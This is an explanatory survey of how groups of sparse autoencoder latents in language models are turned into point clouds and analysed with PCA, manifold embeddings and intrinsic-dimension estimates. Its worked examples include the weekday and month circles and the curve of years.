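# Nonlinear embeddings and intrinsic-dimension estimates for groups of sparse autoencoder latents

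## What is a group of sparse autoencoder latents, and why look for a shape in it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to split the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model, into parts a person can understand, called latents. Many latents match one recognisable topic, but some concepts, such as the day of the week, the year and colour, are spread across a group of latents that make little sense individually. To study such a group, researchers turn it into a cloud of points and check whether the cloud forms a line, a ring, a curved sheet or no particular shape. They plot the cloud after reducing it to two or three dimensions, and they estimate how many dimensions the original cloud fills.

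### Activation vectors and the sparse code

A language model represents each token of text (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers and recomputes the list at every layer. The list for one token at one layer is an activation vector, x. This vector is a point in a space with one axis for each number.

The numbers are hard to interpret one at a time. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined a small model in which the vector had 512 entries, one per artificial neuron. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space, so every neuron helps represent many concepts.

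An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Its first half, the encoder, computes a code z with one non-negative number for each latent:

z = g(Wᵀx + a)

W is a learned matrix, a is a learned offset, and g replaces negative values with zero (in some designs it also zeroes everything but the k largest values). The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

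Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, a fixed vector with as many entries as x, zᵢ is the latent's activation on this input, and b is a constant. The set of decoder directions is called the dictionary, and it usually holds far more directions than x has entries. For example, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on 512-entry vectors. Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂ while penalising activation, typically through the sum of the zᵢ. Because of the penalty, only a few latents are active on any one input, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse.

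Researchers at first hoped that each latent would represent one concept and that its activation would measure the concept's intensity, or the model's confidence in it, according to *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* by the interpretability company Goodfire. This worked for many concepts. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) lists latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script. But it adds that latents correspond to concepts only "ideally", and that concepts differ in how many dimensions they need. For example, one direction may be enough to represent whether a statement is true, but the days of the week take a plane.

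### Why one concept ends up with many latents

A single latent can contribute only nonnegative multiples of one fixed vector, so all the points it produces lie on a ray from the origin. This suits a concept that can be present to a greater or lesser degree. The days of the week instead form a cycle, in which no day is "more" than another. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the seven days in calendar order around a circle, which a single latent cannot produce.

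Two latents are not enough either, because activations cannot be negative. Two directions can reach only the wedge between them, so a circle centred on the origin needs at least three. The sparsity penalty pushes the number higher. Engels and colleagues argue that with only two directions for a two-dimensional concept, both would have to be active together, which the penalty discourages. A larger set, with each direction aimed at a different stretch of the circle, covers every point with one or two active latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this kind of coverage tiling and distinguish it from other ways latents can share a concept.

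Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show tiling in its simplest form. They trained SAEs of several sizes, including 4, 8 and 24 latents, only on points from a circle of radius 1. The decoder directions spread out around the circle, and each latent fired on its own arc. Adding latents kept lowering the training loss slightly until the SAE had dozens of them.

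Trigonometry explains why there is a gain and why it is small. A point that lies on a decoder direction of length 1 needs a total activation of 1. A point halfway between two neighbouring directions, separated by an angle φ, needs both latents, and for an exact reconstruction their activations add up to 1/cos(φ/2). This total is 1.41 with four evenly spaced latents, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24, so adding more latents after that would save almost nothing.

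Small reductions in loss can still matter if the concept is common. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, giving more latents to one frequent concept kept reducing the loss modestly, and an SAE with 100 million latents ended up with only 3 million distinct features. They leave open whether real SAEs behave like this. One reason for doubt is that when they let the toy points vary in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early.

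Tiling does occur in trained language models. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model has to keep track of how many characters the current line already holds. In a dictionary of 10 million latents (from a crosscoder, a close relative of the SAE), they found ten that together cover the range of counts. One fires from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and at most counts two are active at once. The exact count depends on how strongly each of the two fires relative to the other, so neither latent gives it alone.

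The practical reason for looking at groups is that latents with separate labels can cover parts of a single concept. Goodfire describes a set of latents for temperature in which one, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", fires at one end of the scale and another, labelled for extreme heat, fires at the other. Someone reading only the labels would count two concepts. Bhalla and colleagues think the same confusion is behind some known problems with SAEs. They suggest, for example, that dictionaries change from one training run to the next because there are many equally good ways to tile one curve.

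### Manifolds and two kinds of dimension

A manifold is a smooth curve, a smooth surface or a higher-dimensional analogue. Meila and Zhang (2023), in *Manifold learning*, define it as a set that looks like flat space of some dimension d near each of its points. For a circle d is 1, because a small piece of it looks like a piece of a line, and for the Earth's surface d is 2, because a small piece of it looks like a flat map. This d is the manifold's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it.

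The linear dimension, by contrast, is the dimension of the smallest flat space (a line, a plane, ordinary three-dimensional space and so on) that contains the whole manifold.

| Shape | Coordinates that fix a point | Intrinsic dimension | Linear dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line segment | distance from one end | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | angle | 1 | 2 |
| Helix | distance along the coil | 1 | 3 |
| Surface of a sphere | latitude and longitude | 2 | 3 |

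The linear dimension is never smaller than the intrinsic dimension, and it can be much larger, because a curve can bend into as many dimensions as the space has. For example, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activation vectors separately for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages trace a single twisting curve, which has intrinsic dimension 1, but it takes six linear dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a compromise between giving every count its own axis, which would use up far too much of the space, and placing all the counts on a straight line, which would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart.

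It is unsettled how well the word "manifold" describes what happens inside a language model. Bhalla and colleagues describe their own use of it as "partly convention" and "partly hope". Even the standard example, the weekday circle, may not be continuous. Engels and colleagues noted that the points cluster at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between adjacent days, although phrases such as "very late on Monday" did move a point towards the next day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated that test on Llama 3.1 8B with explicit clock times. The time of day moved a point by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a ring. On this evidence, the circular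 order of the days is real, but the arcs between them are an interpolation. The idea of a curve has more support for character counts, which have 150 closely spaced values.

### From a group to a cloud of points

To see the shape that belongs to a group, one has to separate the group's share of an activation vector from everything else in it. The decoder makes this easy, because its output is already a sum. Let G be the set of latents in the group. The group reconstruction keeps their terms and drops the rest:

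x̂ᴳ(x) = Σ zᵢ(x) dᵢ, summed over the latents i in G

Suppose G holds seven latents, one for each day. On the word "Tuesday", the Tuesday latent might have an activation of 3.0 and the Wednesday latent 0.4, with the other five at zero. Dozens of latents outside G are also active, for the grammar, topic and style of the text. The group reconstruction leaves these out and equals 3.0 times the Tuesday direction plus 0.4 times the Wednesday direction. This sum is one point, and the sums for many thousands of tokens form a cloud. Engels and colleagues computed their clouds this way, excluding inputs on which no latent in the group was active. The reconstruction also omits the constant b, which would shift all points equally.

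Raw activation vectors would be a poorer starting point because they shift with context. Gupta and colleagues took short excerpts of web text that end in the name of a day and looked at the raw vectors in the plane of the weekday circle. Points for the same day scattered with a typical radius of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while adjacent days were only 0.90 times the circle's radius apart. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together.

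The group reconstruction can show only what the SAE has assigned to the latents in the group, so a wrong choice of group gives a wrong cloud. Engels and colleagues grouped latents whose decoder directions are similar, while Bhalla and colleagues prefer to group latents by their patterns of joint activity. The cloud's linear dimension also can't exceed the number of latents in the group, so two latents can't reproduce a helix, which spans three dimensions, even if the model contains one.

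### The methods and their common weakness

Such clouds usually have too many dimensions to view directly. Four methods produce pictures of them, and statistical procedures called dimension estimators estimate their intrinsic dimension.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | the points | perpendicular axes, ordered by how much of the variance lies along each, and the points' coordinates on them |
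| Isomap | the points and a number of neighbours | coordinates whose straight-line distances approximate geodesic distances, the lengths of the shortest paths along the manifold |
| Diffusion maps | the points and a scale for what counts as near | coordinates that place two points close together if random walks in short steps from each soon reach the same places |
| Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) | the points, a number of neighbours and a number of output dimensions | a layout, usually flat, that keeps near neighbours near |
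| Dimension estimator | the points and, as a rule, a neighbourhood size | one number, the estimated intrinsic dimension |

All of these methods return an answer whether or not there is a manifold. PCA finds a first and a second axis even in pure noise, because some direction always has the most variance. Isomap, diffusion maps and UMAP assume that the data lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold, which Meila and Zhang call the manifold assumption. Statistical tests of this assumption exist, but Meila and Zhang consider them of no practical use at present because they require information about the manifold that nobody has in advance. *UMAP* (2018), which introduced the method, acknowledges that it can find structure in noise, much as people find constellations among the stars, and leaves detecting such cases to later research.

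Dimension estimates rest on the same assumption. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, point out that a curve can always pass through every point of a finite dataset. They conclude that intrinsic dimension is a property of the distribution behind a dataset, not of the dataset itself. An estimator uses a sample to guess the dimension of that distribution, and a small sample provides little evidence. For example, the averages for the seven weekdays fit into a flat six-dimensional space wherever they lie, because there are only seven of them. A closed curve can also pass through them in any of 360 orders, and each of those curves is a manifold of intrinsic dimension 1.

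## Which points should be plotted, and what does the autoencoder do to their shape?

Before running PCA or any other embedding method on a latent group, researchers choose the latents, the text and which inputs to keep, and some also rescale the points. Each choice affects the shape of the point cloud. The SAE also affects it, and can turn a continuous curve into separate pieces.

### Choosing the latents

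Engels and colleagues compared decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For an SAE with 65,536 latents on the language model Mistral 7B, they linked each latent to the two with the most similar directions, deleted links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated every connected set as a group. This gave about 2,700 groups of 2 to 1,000 latents. They inspected about 2,000 of the groups and found circles for the days of the week and the months, but no other clear case of a concept that needs several dimensions.

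Because the links form chains, a group can include directions that are far apart. For example, when six directions are spaced 60 degrees apart around a circle, neighbours have a similarity of exactly 0.5. The procedure keeps the links between them and so groups all six, even though opposite directions have a similarity of −1. With five evenly spaced directions, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and their similarity is 0.31, so the procedure would delete every link and miss the circle.

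*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) uses k-subspace clustering, which sorts decoder directions into sets that each lie close to a shared low-dimensional flat space. The method does not depend on links between pairs, so it can put all five directions of the circle together. Levinson applied it to an SAE with 16,384 latents on Google's Gemma-2-9B and selected 13 groups of 4 to 26 latents for closer study.

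Bhalla and colleagues doubt that directions are the right thing to compare at all. Two perpendicular directions can span the plane of a circle, and latents that cover distant stretches of one curve need not point in similar directions. Their alternative is to compare firing patterns. Simple counts of joint firing would mislead, because a latent that fires on almost everything co-occurs with every other latent, and because separate concepts often turn up in the same texts. Bhalla and colleagues therefore record only whether each latent fires (s = 1) or not (s = −1), and fit an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets:

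p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the association that remains between latents i and j after controlling for all the others. It is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A standard algorithm for finding communities in networks then groups latents with strong couplings of either sign, so two latents on opposite sides of a circle can end up in the same group even though they never fire together.

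The evidence for preferring couplings to cosine similarity is thin. Bhalla and colleagues took three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and used labelled data to pick three latents for each. They then tested which of five measures scores pairs within a concept higher than pairs from different concepts. The nine latents form nine pairs within concepts and 27 across them. Ising couplings separated the concepts well, and so did a much simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does. Cosine similarity and the correlation of activation strengths failed. This result is a reason not to rely on cosine similarity alone, but it is weak evidence about which measure would best find unknown groups among tens of thousands of latents. Couplings and cosine similarity have both found meaningful groups in full dictionaries. The Ising procedure recovered temperature, colours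 and political bias in an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, along with an unexpected group for imprecision and measurement error in scientific writing.

### From text to points

Once they have a group of latents, researchers run text through the model and the SAE. Levinson used ordinary web text. Bhalla and colleagues wrote templates, such as "They are {age} years old", filled in each value in turn, and kept the activation vector at the last token. Templates hold the context nearly constant and can cover every value evenly. In ordinary text, some values are much more common than others, so parts of the point cloud are dense and others almost empty, which can look like clusters and gaps.

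The next step is to drop every input on which no latent in the group fires, because the group's reconstruction of those inputs is zero. If the group fires on one token in a thousand, keeping these inputs would put 999 of every thousand points at the origin.

Dropping them removes some points that belong in the cloud, because the SAE sometimes misses a concept that is present. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) describe such misses in a vision model, where the latent for an object fires on some patches of the object but not others. In a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest activations, a latent can also be inactive because the context has activated k others more strongly.

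A stricter cut-off can change the shape further. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, plotted only the inputs that most strongly activated each latent of a related kind of autoencoder. They warn that this can leave an "illusory gap" where the weak activations would be. Such a gap could make a filled disc look like a ring.

Researchers then set all latents outside the group to zero and decode. The result lacks any part of the concept that other latents encode, and it includes anything unrelated that the group's latents encode. Both problems can occur even when reconstruction error is low. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on artificial data built from 256 known directions. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet no SAE recovered the full set. For a typical true direction, the most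 similar decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7, and the codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. The SAEs were of the simplest design and the data had many directions active at once, so the figures may not apply to newer designs.

The last two steps are centring, which subtracts the mean of the cloud from every point, and scaling, which divides every point by its length. Centring doesn't change the distances between points, and standard PCA includes it.

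Scaling is optional and changes the shape. It removes differences in how strongly the group fires, so if one latent fires alone with activation 2 on one token and 6 on another, the two tokens become the same point. This can help with a cloud like the weekday one, which Engels and colleagues describe as a cone where distance from the tip reflects intensity. Scaling would reduce that cone to a ring. But scaling gives faint, noisy points as much weight as strong ones. And if strength is what matters about a concept, as when formality runs from slight to extreme along one direction, scaling collapses the whole range to a point.

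The order of centring and scaling also matters. Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with only two latents on a circle. Both latents fired on every input, and the decoder's constant b centred the result on the origin. The group reconstruction omits b, so it is an off-centre circle inside the wedge between the two decoder directions. Centring this circle and then scaling its points to unit length keeps it a circle, but scaling first folds it into an arc, because its near and far sides lie in the same directions from the origin.

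### How an SAE can break a circle

Suppose a model represents a concept as a circle of radius 1, and an SAE covers the circle with six decoder directions of length 1, spaced 60 degrees apart. On each input, only the best-matching latent fires. Its activation is the dot product of its direction and the input, which is cos t when the two are t degrees apart.

No input is more than 30 degrees from its nearest direction, so the activations run from cos 30° = 0.866 to 1. The group reconstructions therefore form six short radial segments, each starting 0.866 from the centre and ending at 1. Half of the points lie in the outer quarter of their segment, at a distance of 0.966 or more from the centre. When an input crosses the midpoint between two directions, its reconstruction jumps 0.866 to the next segment, while each segment is only 0.134 long. Scaling the reconstructions to the same length reduces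 each segment to a single point. Any embedding method run on these reconstructions will show six clusters, although the model's representation has none.

The outcome is different if the two nearest latents can fire together. For an input t degrees from the first direction and 60° − t from the second, the right activations are

z₁ = sin(60° − t) / sin 60° and z₂ = sin t / sin 60°

With these activations, the sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ equals the input exactly, so the group reconstructions form the original circle. Halfway between d₁ and d₂, both activations are 0.577. The six decoder directions are the same in both cases, and only the activations differ.

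*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) explains such breaks in general. As long as the same latents fire, an SAE's output is a linear function of its input plus a constant, so the output consists of flat pieces. If the encoder only replaces negative values with zero (a ReLU), neighbouring pieces join up. In a TopK SAE, or a JumpReLU SAE, which sets every activation below a threshold to zero, the output can jump at the border between two pieces. The paper also shows that SAEs generalise k-means clustering, which replaces each point with the centre of its cluster. The circle with one active latent is close to plain clustering, and scaling makes the resemblance complete, because every input then becomes one of six fixed points.

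Group reconstructions can preserve a shape without breaks. Engels and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE with 64 latents on points from two circles in perpendicular planes. They grouped the latents by direction, and the group reconstructions recovered both circles almost exactly.

Clusters in a cloud of group reconstructions are therefore ambiguous. Seven tight clusters for the days of the week could mean that the model has seven separate states, or that it has a continuous ring and the SAE has assigned one latent to each seventh of it.

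### Capture, shattering and dilution

How trained SAEs divide up a manifold is the main subject of Bhalla and colleagues, who distinguish three regimes. Let k be the manifold's linear dimension, which is 2 for a circle. An SAE captures the manifold if there is one fixed set S of at most k latents such that

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summed over the latents i in S

for every point x on the manifold, where ε is a small permitted error. The latents in S then work like coordinate axes, and the same few are in use everywhere on the manifold.

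The other two regimes are forms of tiling and involve many more than k latents. In shattering, different parts of the manifold activate almost entirely different latents, as in the circle with one active latent at a time. In dilution, several latents are active at each point and the active sets of different points overlap heavily, but no set of k latents accounts for the whole manifold.

The Ising couplings are mostly positive under capture, mostly negative under shattering and mixed under dilution. For example, the circle with two active latents has six latents in total, which form 15 pairs. The six pairs of neighbours sometimes fire together, and the other nine pairs never do. This mixture puts the circle in the dilution regime, even though the reconstruction is perfect.

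The shape can still be recovered under dilution, but only if all the latents are found. If one of the six is missing from the group, a third of the circle is replaced by two straight lines running to the centre. Dilution also makes the latents harder to find, because mixed couplings do not form clear communities. Bhalla and colleagues therefore add a check that each candidate group's activations fill only a few dimensions.

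They also prove that capture must occur under certain conditions, one of which is that every pair of directions in the dictionary has an absolute cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle. A tiled circle always fails this condition because it needs at least three directions, and among any three directions in a plane, two have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5. The theorem also assumes an idealised encoder rather than a trained one, so it shows when capture is possible but not how often training leads to it.

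To study what training does, Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark of 48 manifolds: six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat discs and line segments. They placed each one at a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one random point from each of four manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these data points and varied the number of active latents from 3 to 25. For each manifold, they then chose the few decoder directions that best explained its contribution, kept only the activations of those latents, and measured how much of the manifold's variance remained.

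Capture was best with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and with more, the SAEs moved into dilution. Even the best case must fall short of full capture. The eight types have an average linear dimension of 2.6, so capturing four manifolds at once would take about ten active latents. The result is better evidence that a favourable range exists than that SAEs within it fully capture the manifolds.

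Grouping the latents afterwards worked better. The Ising couplings matched the true division into manifolds most clearly with about 8 to 16 active latents, and decoding through the resulting groups reproduced all eight types of shape. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a follow-up by Fel, Kowal and Byun from the same company, reports that standard SAEs recovered the manifolds in similar artificial data badly, even with the best directions picked for each one. The two findings are compatible because Fel and colleagues allowed the SAE only as many directions per manifold as one block of their own method contains, which is too few for a diluted manifold. Their method trains directions in blocks that switch on and off together, so the directions don't need to be grouped afterwards.

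Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, each with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They repeated the variance measurement on concepts such as age, temperature and colour. On average, the variance explained kept rising as they added latents and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the manifolds' linear dimensions. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

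A plot of years can have the wrong shape if the group leaves out some of the relevant latents, even when every latent in it is a real part of the concept. In most of the SAEs, some latents respond to the last digit of the year, and so fire on every tenth year, while others carry information about the decade. A group with only last-digit latents would put 1923 and 1933 in nearly the same place, and its plot could show a closed loop of ten positions where the model has a helix of 199 years.

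### Four clouds from one group

Group reconstructions are only one of the clouds that researchers can draw from a group. They can also project the full activation vectors onto the span of the group's decoder directions, which means replacing each vector with the nearest point that some combination of those directions can reach. A third option is to use the latents' activations as coordinates directly, with one axis per latent and no decoding. The decoder directions themselves make up a fourth cloud, with one point per latent. For the circle with six directions, the four clouds look like this:

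| Cloud | If one latent fires at a time | If the two nearest latents fire with the right strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Group reconstructions | six short segments, arranged in a ring | the circle |
| Activations projected onto the decoder span | the circle | the circle |
| Latent activations as coordinates | six short segments on six perpendicular axes | a closed loop in six dimensions |
| Decoder directions | six corners of a hexagon | six corners of a hexagon |

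Latent activations are the least reliable points to plot when latents fire one at a time. Each latent has its own perpendicular axis, so every segment of the circle is equally far from every other one, and their order around the circle is lost. Decoding the activations restores the order, because neighbouring latents have similar decoder directions.

Projection doesn't use the encoder, so it can't produce clusters by switching latents on and off. But the projected points still vary with the context, because decoder directions outside the group are rarely exactly perpendicular to the group's span. If an unrelated latent has an activation of 5 and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the span, it shifts the projected point by 0.5, which is half the radius of the circle in the example. Gupta and colleagues found this kind of scatter in raw weekday vectors from web text. With more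 uniform prompts, the projection can be clean. Engels and colleagues projected Mistral's activations on short weekday arithmetic problems onto the plane they had found through the SAE, and the points formed a circle.

Bhalla and colleagues compared the first three clouds for days and colours, using three latents for each concept. The projection most closely matched their standard, a PCA plot of the full activation vectors. But the comparison favours projection in three ways. First, the projection and the standard are both linear views of the same activation vectors, while the other two clouds pass through the encoder. Second, the sentences came from templates, which keep interference from the context low. Third, three latents are few for a concept that an SAE has spread over many. This hurts the group reconstructions most, because an input contributes nothing to them if none of the three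 latents fires. The ranking could change on ordinary text and with a more complete group of latents.

Of the two main candidates, group reconstructions filter out the context but can break a curve or lose part of it, while projections keep the curve whole but add interference. If the reconstructions form clusters and the projections fill the gaps between them, the encoder is a likely cause of the gaps, as long as the scatter from the context is smaller than the gaps.

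Unlike the other three clouds, the decoder directions show how the SAE's latents are arranged and don't change with the inputs. In the example, they form the same hexagon whether the reconstruction is broken or perfect. They also give few points, since a group of seven latents has only seven directions. Researchers can also represent each latent by the list of inputs on which it fires. Hindupur and colleagues made PCA plots of this kind for SAEs trained on a formal language, to see whether latents specialised in particular parts of speech. They also plotted one point per token, placed according to the latents that fire on it.

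## What has PCA found in latent groups?

Researchers usually start with principal component analysis (PCA) to see the shape of a latent group. Most of the known shapes, including the weekday circle, first appeared in PCA plots. Some of those plots made the shapes look simpler than they are.

### How PCA works

PCA finds the directions in which a cloud of points is widest. For n points p₁, …, pₙ with mean p̄, it starts from the covariance matrix:

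C = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)(pᵢ − p̄)ᵀ

The variance of the cloud along any unit vector v is vᵀCv. PCA uses the eigenvectors of C, the directions v that satisfy Cv = λv for some number λ, called the eigenvalue. The variance along an eigenvector equals its eigenvalue. Component 1 is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so it is the direction of greatest variance. Component 2 is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to component 1, and so on.

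Point i's coordinate on component j is vⱼ·(pᵢ − p̄). Component j explains a share of the variance equal to λⱼ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. For points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, two eigenvalues are 0.5 and the rest are zero, so components 1 and 2 each explain half the variance and a two-dimensional plot of them loses no information.

PCA is a good first view because it has no neighbourhood size to set and no random starting layout. The same points always give the same plot, except that it may be mirrored or, if eigenvalues are tied as they are for the circle, rotated. PCA is also a linear projection, so it can bring two points closer together but can't move them further apart. It therefore never tears a continuous curve, and a gap in the plot is always a gap in the cloud, although the SAE may have introduced it. However, points that coincide in the plot may be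 far apart in the cloud.

### Circles for days, months and years

The founding study is a 2024 paper by Engels and colleagues, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Besides Mistral 7B, they studied GPT-2 small, a much smaller model that OpenAI released in 2019. They sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 groups by the angles between decoder directions, using spectral clustering, which divides a network of similarities into closely connected parts. For layer 8 of Mistral, they used their simpler method of linking similar directions. They then computed the group reconstructions, ran PCA on each group and looked through the plots, including those of about 500 of the GPT-2 groups.

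Three of the GPT-2 groups formed rings, with the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each in order. In the Mistral rings, which covered only days and months, points for the weekend fell between Saturday and Sunday, and points for "winter" fell between December and January. The other points clustered at the corners of a heptagon for days and a dodecagon for months.

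Engels and colleagues picked out these groups by eye and showed the components in which the ring was clearest. Such a search could turn up a few ring-like clouds by accident, but it would not put the labels in order, so the order is much stronger evidence than the ring shape. Twelve months can be arranged around a ring in about 20 million ways, counting mirror images as the same, and PCA receives no information about the calendar.

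### Why the ring was in components 2 and 3

In most of these groups, the ring appeared in the plane of components 2 and 3, rather than components 1 and 2, where one would normally look first. Component 1 was what Engels and colleagues call an "intensity" direction, along which points differ in how strongly the group fires. The ring's radius grew with intensity, so the cloud resembled a cone.

A simple model shows when this happens. Suppose every point has the form

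p = s(hu + r cos θ e₁ + r sin θ e₂)

where s is the intensity, θ is the position on the ring, u is the axis of the cone, and e₁ and e₂ span the plane of the ring. The numbers h and r set the cone's height and radius at intensity 1. If all positions are equally common and intensity doesn't depend on position, the variances are:

- along the axis: h² Var(s)
- along each of the ring's two directions: r² E[s²]/2

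For example, if s has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance is 0.25h² along the axis and 0.625r² along each direction of the ring, so the axis becomes component 1 when h is more than about 1.6 times r. More generally, intensity is component 1 when the cone is narrow and the group's activity varies a lot. If every token had the same intensity, the axis would have no variance and the ring would occupy components 1 and 2.

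Engels and colleagues saw the ring in components 1 and 2 when they ran PCA on whole activation vectors from short weekday and month arithmetic problems. This is probably because every problem names a day or a month in the same sentence template, so intensity hardly varies.

Component 1 may not always be intensity. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) describes two ways to check and applies them to whole activation vectors from Google's Gemma 3 4B. One is to correlate each point's coordinate on component 1 with the length of its vector. The other is to scale all the vectors to the same length and run PCA again. Both would work equally well on group reconstructions.

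### Two tests for a concept that needs a plane

A cloud of points that fills a plane can represent two unrelated one-dimensional concepts rather than a single two-dimensional one. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. They devised a test for each case.

The separability index measures how far the cloud is from splitting into independent parts:

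S = min I(a; b), over all rotations

I(a; b) is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing a reveals about b. The index S is meant to rule out pairs like latitude and longitude. Both are present whenever a text names a place, but if knowing one reveals nothing about the other, S is zero and there is no reason to treat them as one feature. S is high for a ring, because a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions, however the ring is rotated. To estimate S, Engels and colleagues divided the plane into a 40-by-40 grid and repeated the calculation for 1,000 angles.

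The ε-mixture index finds the largest share of points that fits inside one narrow band:

M = max P(|v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²]), over all directions v and offsets c

Here f is a point in the plane, and ε, set to 0.1, controls the width of the band. If two latents never fire together, their points form an L, and a band along one arm contains at least half of them. A high M therefore suggests that the cloud is a mixture of simpler features, such as separate latents for different breeds of dog.

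A group with a high S and a low M is a good candidate for a truly two-dimensional concept. For each of the 1,000 GPT-2 groups, Engels and colleagues averaged both indices over the planes of components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, then ranked the groups by S × (1 − M). The days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Combining the two indices another way moved the days to 8th and the years to 12th, but the months to 105th.

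All three known groups ranked in the top 3% on the main score, so the indices can narrow a search, but a high score doesn't show that a group contains a ring. Tight clumps score well on separability almost wherever they lie, because a clump's position on one axis usually predicts its position on the other. The mixture index penalises clumps only slightly. With ε at 0.1, M is about 0.22 for a perfect circle and 0.29 for seven equal clumps at the corners of a heptagon, because a band can pass through two of the clumps.

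Engels and colleagues were unsure why they found so few interpretable groups. They suggest that they may have failed to understand some high-scoring groups, that their clustering may have been too weak, that most such features may have more than two dimensions, or that there may not be many. Their tests could easily miss features with more dimensions because they examined only one plane at a time.

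### The rings are not flat

A year later, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, looked at the same groups in three dimensions. They scaled every group reconstruction to length 1 before running PCA. If the reconstructions formed an exact cone, this scaling would remove the intensity direction and leave a flat ring, with no variance in component 3.

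Mistral's days and months formed closed loops that also moved up and down along the third principal component. Earlier plots left out this component, so the loops looked like flat circles. The up-and-down movement may be a harmonic, a faster oscillation along the same loop, in which case it adds no new degree of freedom.

The result for the GPT-2 years changed more. Modell and colleagues kept only tokens for the years themselves and found that the years run in order along a single curve that bends through all three dimensions. They treat it as a line from 1900 to 1999 rather than a loop, which fits the concept better because 1999 is not next to 1900 the way December is next to January. A long bent curve can look like a ring when it is projected onto a plane.

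The SAE could cause part of the bending. If one latent fires at a time, scaling turns the weekday cloud into seven fixed points, and seven decoder directions rarely lie in exactly one plane. But Modell and colleagues also found bent loops without an SAE. They embedded the names of colours and the dates of the year with an OpenAI model that turns a whole text into one vector, and PCA showed a distorted loop for each set.

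They also suggest that bending might be useful to a model because later layers read a representation largely through linear projections. A projection can recover a quantity z that lies along a simple arc, and if the curve also bends into other dimensions, different projections can recover z², z³ and other functions of z. The plots don't test this hypothesis about why the bends exist.

### What PCA has shown in groups found in 2026

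In 2026, researchers studied groups with several new shapes, many of which need more than two dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues ran PCA on whole activation vectors from Llama 3.1 8B and found that colours form a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. They then rebuilt such shapes from increasing numbers of SAE latents. With few latents, the PCA plots showed only fragments. Each additional latent filled in another small region, so the smooth shape formed from nearly straight pieces.

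Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, re-examined the months in Mistral 7B. They reduced the influence of context by centring the activation vectors within each sentence template, and PCA in three dimensions again showed a ring. In the SAE from Engels and colleagues, they then identified 77 latents that respond to month names. The 12 that contributed most to the ring accounted for only 28% of the activity of all 77, so a group with as many latents as there are months would leave out most of this activity.

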